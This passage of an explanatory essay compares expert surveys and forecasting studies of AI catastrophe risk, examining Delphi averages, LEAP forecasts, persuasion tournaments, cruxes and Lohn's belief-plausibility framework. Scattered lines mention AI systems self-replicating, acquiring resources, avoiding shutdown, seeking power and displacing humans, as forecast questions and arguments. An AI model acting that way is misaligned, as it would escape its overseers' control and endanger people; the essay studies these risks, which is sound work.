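Saeri and colleagues report that most experts expected a middling amount of harm but disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. An average can hide this disagreement, since a mean of 20% could come from a panel in which everyone said 20%, or from one in which a fifth were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. The experts disagreed more about risks without a historical record, such as dangerous capabilities or AI with goals of its own, than about cybercrime, where past losses give some guide. In written comments on AI with its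 own goals, some said the danger could quickly become catastrophic, while others said that present designs have no goals to pursue.

The 10% figure is easy to misread. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that the experts saw a 10% chance of AI causing catastrophic harm within five years, as if they had given one estimate for AI as a whole. The experts never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe. If their average estimates were right, that chance would be at least 21.5%, the highest average for any single risk. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues think the catastrophes are probably correlated, which would make the chance lower than if they were independent, but they did not ask the experts how much lower.

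### Where the panel agreed

Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus on vulnerability, meaning how exposed each group is to a risk, and on responsibility for dealing with it, but not on severity. Experts rated vulnerability and responsibility from 1 to 5. The researchers declared consensus if at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median and a large enough share matched the median exactly. That share is more than 60% in the paper's methods section but more than 50% in an appendix.

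By this measure, the experts agreed mostly at the extremes. They reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable" and in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". The consensus rule may explain a little of this difference. When the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half the experts must have chosen 5, so they meet the 50% condition almost automatically. The 90% condition is harder to meet when the median is 5 than when it is 3, because only two ratings are within one point of 5, while three are within one point of 3.

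The experts judged users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, with medians of 4 or 5 for almost every risk. They mostly rated the public's responsibility 2 or 3. A few disagreed, including one who compared developers to knife makers, who would end up selling blunt knives if people blamed them for stabbings.

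The experts agreed more about who should act than about how likely a catastrophe is, and their agreement about who should act matters more for accountability. They could assign responsibility without agreeing on the probabilities. But these were people who study AI risk. Of the 227 who gave an employer, nine worked at frontier AI companies and twelve in government, so the two groups that were given most of the responsibility had little say in assigning it. The survey also used a single rating for capability, obligation and causal influence, so two experts who both gave developers a 5 may have meant different things.

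Saeri and colleagues admit that their data cannot show how best to hold each group accountable. Their public summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less careful. It says the experts "point to" enforceable rules and international coordination, although the researchers had not asked them which measures would work.

There was little agreement on priorities either. When asked to choose up to three risks that worried them most, 26.8% of the experts chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular answer. If every expert had picked three at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

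### How much weight the Delphi figures can bear

The panel was probably more worried than AI experts in general. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from a database and through referrals, and 163 took part. The rest of the panel nominated themselves or came through professional networks, and the researchers acknowledge that volunteers for such a survey may be unusually concerned. Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, so the figure for environmental harm comes from about 34 people who specialise in it. About 79% of the panel lived in Europe or North America. The panel members were specialists in AI risk but had no tested record of forecasting.

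The severity scale was also imprecise. During testing, the researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. The scale then had no level for a loss of $50 billion. The top level also included harms that nobody can count in deaths or dollars, such as a global loss of privacy. Someone could reasonably give such an outcome a 10% chance without expecting mass deaths. In earlier forecasting tournaments, which defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

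Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That holds for a 10% chance that engineers have calculated for a dam, but the Delphi averages summarise what a group of people believe, according to the paper's own notes. A regulator who treated them as measured frequencies would repeat the mistake of the 1975 reactor study.

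### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel is better suited to questions about probability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who regularly make forecasts precise enough for events to prove them wrong. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered separately for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

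| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists both said the rows differ because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen as AI advanced. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

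Both experts and superforecasters expect smaller disasters. The median probability given to an event by 2050 that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Forecasters were most often thinking of cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. In earlier studies, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities than experts to extreme outcomes such as extinction. They are, if anything, more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters, so the two groups seem to disagree mainly about the extremes.

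These forecasts do not fit well with the Delphi averages. LEAP's experts thought that if the smaller event happens by 2050, there is a one in four chance of it happening by 2031. Combined with their 62% forecast for 2050, that implies about a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel's average estimate for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone was 21.5% by late 2030. Both surveys counted events with $100 billion in losses, but LEAP also counted any event with 50 deaths, so its estimate should have been higher.

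Several differences could account for this. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very high estimates can raise a lot, while LEAP's are medians, which such estimates hardly affect. LEAP asked about a single event, whereas a Delphi expert could add up five years of losses from fraud and hacking or consider harms not measured in money. The two surveys also asked different people. Nobody has run the surveys in a way that shows how much each difference matters.

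### Is the disagreement about speed?

Going by the LEAP table, people might agree about the danger of a given kind of AI and disagree only about when it will arrive. Suppose two experts both accept the median figures for 2050, 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress, and consider no other scenarios. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance, so her overall estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%. The other gives it a 90% chance and arrives at 4.6%. Any such estimate must fall between 1% and 5%, so disagreement about speed alone cannot make theirs differ by more than a factor of five.

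The two camps in the institute's adversarial collaboration gave estimates of 0.12% and 20%, which differ by a factor of about 167. Three fivefold differences multiplied together would produce a factor of only 125. On these numbers, disagreement about speed explains some, but not most, of the gap.

The calculation probably understates the importance of speed, though. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, and an expert who imagines slow progress until then may still expect rapid progress in the 2040s, so her estimate for 2050 would already include the risk from it. The people with the highest estimates are often thinking of systems far beyond the best humans, which the median forecaster may not have had in mind even under rapid progress. Some experts' own two figures may also be much further apart than the medians of 1% and 5%. And the camps were estimating a worse outcome than the deaths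 of a tenth of humanity, and its likelihood could depend more on how capable AI becomes.

Estimates of ordinary harms depend much less on how fast AI progresses. LEAP's median expert forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 would be $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, about 1.5 times as much. So people who disagree about the pace of AI could make similar plans against fraud.

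Timelines are a more direct test, and at first sight they show little disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the previous survey wave, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. AGI here means AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work. Three years is a small difference for two groups whose estimates of extinction risk have historically been far apart.

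Researchers disagree more about one route to rapid progress, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees agreed that such self-improvement was possible but not on when it might come, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased systems, but they also work in places where nearly everyone expects fast progress, so the interviews can't show which group is better informed.

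In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, and that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes his respondents as two camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. For the first camp, faster progress mostly means a better tool, so if the two camps agreed on a timeline, that would not end their disagreement.

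Sceptics might worry if they read more, but the correlation between reading and worry would also appear if people who were already worried chose to read more. People who know a lot of theology are more likely than average to believe in God, but an atheist would not accept this as evidence that God exists. An experiment that taught the concepts to randomly chosen researchers and measured their estimates before and after would be more informative.

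Field's two camps are consistent with Koçak and colleagues' finding that disagreements about causes were more common than disagreements about forecasts in podcast interviews. Both studies suggest that disagreement about causes is a larger obstacle to a shared account of the risks than disagreement about timing.

### Who answers, and what the question says

Survey results differ partly because the surveys ask different people. Katja Grace led large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and describes the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a Harvard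 event on the subject asked the audience nearly the same question, and that the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

The Harvard audience's median was about ten times as high, probably mainly because its members had chosen to spend an evening on AI and extinction. They also answered more than two years later, picked from a list of ranges, and saw the word "unimpeded" added to the question. Selection can work in the opposite direction too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

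Experts can agree more about policy than about the probability of harm. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% could both give that answer.

The wording of a question alone can produce gaps as large as those between the camps. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. The answers also change over time. Only a year earlier, the estimate for tasks was 2060.

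Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of familiar events such as a lightning strike, and their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Perhaps people treat 1% as the smallest answer available on a percentage scale, while the lightning example leads them to think of very rare events. Neither median is a very reliable measure of what people believed before they were asked.

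Professional forecasters can run into a similar problem. In LEAP's first wave, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked its panel what share of LEAP's members would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. It initially reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. Critics objected in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who is sure that 2030 will be a borderline case, with half the panel choosing "rapid" and half "moderate", should answer 50% for rapid, even though she doesn't expect a world that clearly fits the rapid description.

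The institute accepted the objection and had changed the text by early December. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now gives the result as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The correction is a good example of a forum working well, because outsiders questioned a number and its producers withdrew a claim. It also means that anyone calculating an overall risk from LEAP cannot simply use the 23% as the weight on the rapid column.

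Another criticism was that even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs of up to eight hours, and forecasters had no option for less progress. One of the researchers replied that forecasters could choose "slow" as the best match for anything slower, and that some of them thought the scenario had already arrived. So even people reading the same description disagreed about what the systems of 2025 could do. Anyone comparing risk estimates between surveys should probably ignore a twofold or threefold difference unless the questions match exactly. Differences within one survey are better evidence of real disagreement.

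### Reporting ignorance separately

Experts may not know how to estimate the risk even when the question is perfectly worded. After giving his estimate of 10%, Hinton added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." A percentage alone doesn't show that uncertainty. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to record it. He borrows his method from Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability for cases where evidence is scarce.

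His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three different questions about the next roll have three different answers:

- How confident can you be, on the evidence, that a star will come up? You know of one star on six sides, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this *Belief*.
- How far is a star still possible? Only two sides are certainly blank, so the answer is 4/6, which he calls *Plausibility*.
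- How likely is a star? If the hidden sides are like those you have seen, the answer is 1/3.

The difference between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three hidden sides. If you turned the die over and looked at them, Belief and Plausibility would be equal.

For AI, Lohn proposes that each expert give three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, and Plausibility is *C* + *I*. To get a single probability, he leaves out the ignorance and calculates *C* / (*C* + *N*). In the die example, *C*, *N* and *I* are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives the correct probability of 1/3.

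Two experts who both say "25%" could mean very different things. One might have the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0]. She thinks she knows everything relevant, and three quarters of her evidence is against catastrophe, so her Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. The other might have [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. He has almost no evidence either way, and what little he has is three to one against. His probability is also 25% (0.001 / 0.004), but his Belief is 0.1% and his Plausibility is 99.7%. A minister who heard only "25%" from each would not know that the second expert was mostly guessing.

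Lohn then applies this to the adversarial collaboration, whose two groups he puts at 0.1% and 25%. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, but would disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know.

If real triplets looked like this, the two camps would agree in a way that their percentages don't show. But Lohn chose the numbers to show that such agreement is mathematically possible, and he says that what is known about the camps suggests otherwise. The concerned group's argument from extinct species suggests a high *C*, and the sceptics' expectation of slow change suggests a high *N*, so they probably disagreed about the evidence on both sides.

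The apparent agreement also depends on how one converts a triplet into a probability. Another common rule divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which makes the probability *C* + *I*/2. The results are quite different:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, leaving out ignorance | Probability, dividing ignorance equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
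| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| Sceptics, [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% | 25.05% |
| Concerned group, [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% | 49.95% |

Under the second rule, the sceptics and the concerned group are a factor of two apart instead of 250, even though their evidence is the same. Lohn's own rule is also sensitive to small changes when ignorance is high. If the expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] moved 0.002 from *N* to ignorance, his probability would rise from 25% to 50%.

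The result of combining several experts' estimates also depends on what their uncertainty means and which rule is used to combine them. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remainder is ignorance for both, they have no evidence against catastrophe, and their combined Belief rises to 32%. If the remainder is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, each expert's confidence in catastrophe conflicts with the other's confidence in safety. The amount of conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.29. One standard rule treats this conflict as ignorance, which gives a combined Belief of 3%. Another spreads it over the outcomes in proportion and gives 4.2%.

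Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Most AI experts have read the same papers, so Lohn suggests a third method for them that works more like an average. He concedes that the choice of method can lead to paradoxical results, and that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to quantify the unknowable.

Estimates with high ignorance are also easy to agree with and hard to test. Nearly everyone in the debate could sign a statement that catastrophe is plausible but unproven, including people who want to stop frontier development and people who would leave it alone. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that predictions of extinction are already too vague to disprove. A forecaster who regularly gives 10% to things that happen half the time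 has a poor record, but an answer of "Belief 0.1%, Plausibility 99.7%" is much harder to fault because almost any outcome is compatible with it.

A range from 0.1% to 99.7% also doesn't help with a decision, because almost any cut-off falls inside it. Decision-makers still have to choose a number, or a principle for acting without one, and two people with the same triplet of estimates may choose differently.

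The two extra questions are more useful than the arithmetic. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, as well as how probable it is. A parliamentary committee could put all three questions to a company's chief scientist and then ask what the evidence consists of. If the scientist and another expert disagreed only about the evidence against a catastrophe, the committee would know which tests to demand. Keeping the probabilities in the record would also stop anyone from using a shared admission of ignorance to hide a 250-fold difference between estimates.

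## What happens when people who disagree work through it

Experts in the Delphi study could read each other's reasons, but nobody asked them to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people with very different views of AI risk and asked them to debate their differences.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some questions were due to resolve within two years, and others were about the year 2100. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both in discussion with a team.

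Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute looked for another way to reward care. It paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and also predicted other participants' forecasts accurately. The median estimates for 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction, from any cause | 6% | 1% |
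| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

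They think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if the participants were looking for support for what they already believed, knowing that nobody would check their long-range forecasts for decades. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range estimates.

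The overestimate was clearly a mistake. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses humans would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The superforecasters, who had less extreme views to defend, did not change their forecasts much either.

The format may also have been part of the problem. In comments under the institute's announcement, one participant doubted he had ever changed his mind in a written thread where people reply days apart, and said he had wanted to set up calls. Another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous people, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These are a few people's recollections,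 but they suggest that even open-minded people might not have learned much from each other in this setting.

### Checking the forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on them. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules predict these well.

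Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Models' score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Models' score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Models' score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

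The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure. The actual amount was about 10,000 tonnes. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This may partly explain why the overall scores were so close.

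The people who were best at short-range questions did not share a view of the long-range risks. The institute had hoped they would, because their agreement would have been a reason to trust that view. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed.

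Even if the experts were less wrong about AI in particular, that gives us limited reason to prefer their 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%. The four AI results mostly reflect one surprise, that models improved faster than people expected, and a forecaster who is right about speed can still be wrong about danger. When the superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence, or AI with a comparably large effect on the world, would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold, to about 1%. That is still only a third of the experts' estimate, which assumed nothing about speed.

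Most of the remaining short-range questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Eight weeks on AI alone

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the adversarial collaboration, a second attempt with fewer people and one subject. The results also appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 concerned participants, all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of the concerned group, and others came through the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on extinction risks. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls.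 The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group became less worried. It is not clear that persuasion caused this. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

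The institute tested four explanations for the disagreement. It found moderate evidence against one of them, that the participants were careless or had misunderstood each other, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. In an interview for Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have brought agreement. Nobody has tried working that long, and the concerned group spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics. But poor communication is a much less plausible explanation for disagreement here than it was in 2022.

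The other three explanations were that the groups expected different things in the next few years, that they expected different things in the long run, and that they had different worldviews.

### What a crux is worth

If the groups disagreed about the next few years, they should have been able to name events that would settle the disagreement. The institute asked them to look for cruxes, mostly questions that would be answered by 2030, and measured how much they would learn from each answer.

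The institute illustrates a good crux with a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. There is a piece of good news that she thinks has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. If it does, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to equal her present estimate:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If it came to anything else, she would already know which way she was going to change her mind, and should change it now.

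A fall from 25% to 6.2% is dramatic, but she expects it only one time in five. The other four times she becomes slightly more worried. One can measure what she stands to learn with *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a probability *p* it is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a question whose answer is known has none. Her 25% corresponds to 0.811 bits. After the crux resolves she will have 0.335 bits if the news is good and 0.878 if it isn't, which averages 0.769. So the crux should remove 0.042 bits, or about 5% of her uncertainty. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

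The institute gives a similar example of a sceptic whose estimate is 1%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of bad news that would raise it to 3.37%, and without that news it would drop to 0.41%. The same calculation gives a reduction of about 9%. At least half the participants in each group had a crux that was 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle.

Finding out whether a crux event happened can teach both people something and still leave them as far apart as before. If they agree on how likely the event is, the average future gap between their estimates equals the present gap, because each person's average future estimate equals their present one. The exception is when the person with the higher estimate might end up with the lower one. The gap shrinks on average only if they disagree about how likely the event is, and it shrinks by much only if the event would also change their estimates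 a lot.

The best crux for bringing the groups together shows how this works. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said in Rodriguez and Harris's interview that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned participant's figures below are invented to go with his:

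| | Chance of the finding | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't | Estimate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 20% | 33% | 23% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 1% | 0.09% | 0.1% |

An onlooker who gives the finding a 10% chance would expect the concerned participant to end up at 24% on average and the sceptic at 0.18%. The gap between them would shrink from 24.9 points to 23.8, so resolving the crux would close a little over 4% of it. The institute's own figure for the median pair of participants was a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48, or about 5%.

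The average combines two quite different outcomes. If the finding never comes, which is much more likely, the concerned participant becomes less worried and the gap narrows by two points. If it does, both people become more worried and the gap in this example widens to 32 points. Yet the two estimates now differ by a factor of 33 instead of 250, because the sceptic has multiplied hers by about ten. Most people would call that a large change of mind, but it barely shows when the gap is measured in percentage points.

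It is also just large enough to matter for policy, since it would bring the sceptics exactly to the 1% cut-off for the middle measure in the earlier cost calculation. The imaginary sceptic who agreed to an if-then rule thought no catastrophe could happen without the warning sign, but the real sceptics evidently disagree. They put the chance of the finding at 1% and the chance of catastrophe after it at 1%, which multiply to 0.01%, a tenth of their total estimate. The other nine tenths of the risk they see lies in futures where METR reports no such finding by 2030. An if-then rule that relied on this finding alone would therefore miss most of the risk the sceptics see.

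Other cruxes tended to matter to only one group. The concerned participants cared about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They also cared about whether major powers would declare war on each other and fight for at least a year. Karger thought they might expect such a war to speed up investment in AI. The sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. They wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world before they believed theoretical arguments that it would occur. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, were poor cruxes for both groups.

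These results make the second explanation unlikely, at least for the questions the participants thought of. A break-in or an escape by an AI system would not automatically settle the METR question, which depends on an independent body's conclusion about several abilities together.

### A thousand years

The institute found much more support for the third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the long run. Both groups expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The institute also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The median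 answer was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

The groups came surprisingly close on a longer-term and broader question: how likely AI is, within the next thousand years, to cause human extinction, halve the population, or reduce human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, took this to mean that the sceptics aren't confident things will go well and just think things will take longer to go badly. That is partly right, but the institute also asked about a wider range of outcomes, not only a longer period. If the sceptics' 30% came from an equal chance of disaster every year, the chance by 2100 would be about 2.7%, over 20 times their estimate of an existential catastrophe by that date. So either they think the danger is lower this century than later, or much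 of their 30% consists of outcomes that are terrible but fall short of existential catastrophe, or both. The published medians don't show how much each explanation contributes.

The difference in timing affects what people want governments to do. A person who expects the danger around 2045 wants the present government to act. Someone who expects it around 2450 can reasonably leave most of the work to later generations, who will know far more about the technology. Both could sign a statement that AI may eventually be disastrous and then vote against each other on AI bills.

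The fourth explanation, differences in worldview, also had support. These differences included the groups' starting points and how much they trusted long theoretical arguments. The 2022 tournament also supports this explanation, because people who gave high risk estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too. Karger suggested that such people may think the world is more fragile. If so, new evidence about AI models would address only part of the disagreement.

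One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is probably because people would infer that their peers had seen important new evidence, though conformity could also play a part. Either way, a few respected sceptics who became worried, or worried experts who became less so, might change more minds than another round of debate between the groups.

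### An hour with newcomers

People without a settled view are much easier to persuade. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience then had 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed attendees before and after the event, and describe the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

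Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The mean rose by six points. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, which overstates the shift because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
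|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Two of the ten self-described experts account for the whole fall in the last row, so it may well be chance. The trend among the other groups is clearer. About an hour's exposure moved newcomers by 12 points, whereas eight weeks of argument in the adversarial collaboration moved the median sceptic by 0.02 points. The Harvard groups started with similar estimates, but the persuasive talk spread them further apart and left the people who knew least the most worried.

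The newcomers also gained the most confidence, which doesn't necessarily mean they had learned something true. They had come to hear a speaker with a strong view, and some may have felt pressure to agree with him even on an anonymous form. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard an equally able sceptic, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. A good test would randomly assign people to hear a case for or against the danger and survey them again some months later. Without such a test, it is hard to say whether public events would move people towards the right answer or towards the view of whichever speaker they heard last.

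### Mapping the arguments

Researchers can also study a disagreement without bringing the people together, as Koçak and colleagues did using podcast interviews. The version of their paper revised in September 2026 covers episodes from 2018 to 2026 and compares guests who had never met. They used language models to break each guest's views down into conclusions and premises, including premises the guest seemed to take for granted.

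The researchers then paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the models judged that one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. The figure was 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. People who argue about extinction mostly do contradict each other, unlike those who argue about AI companions, who are often talking about different things.

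For each contradiction, the models listed the premises that clashed and marked some as *roots*, meaning clashes that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are an example. LeCun thinks that catastrophic risks are manageable. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven clashes between them and three roots:

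- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could good AI systems contain rogue ones, so that people recover from a failure?
- Does the history of countermeasures to new technology apply to a disaster that allows no second chance?

The other four disagreements followed from the question about gradual improvement. One was about whether developers could reliably build in a rule such as "obey humans".

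Disputes over present facts were rarer than one would expect across the whole debate. Facts made up 39% of the premises on the two sides but only 19% of the roots of the disagreement. Optimists and pessimists can agree on what a model does today and disagree completely about what its successors will do. Koçak and colleagues grouped the arguments by mechanism. The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. A common optimistic argument was that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it and it does not evolve.

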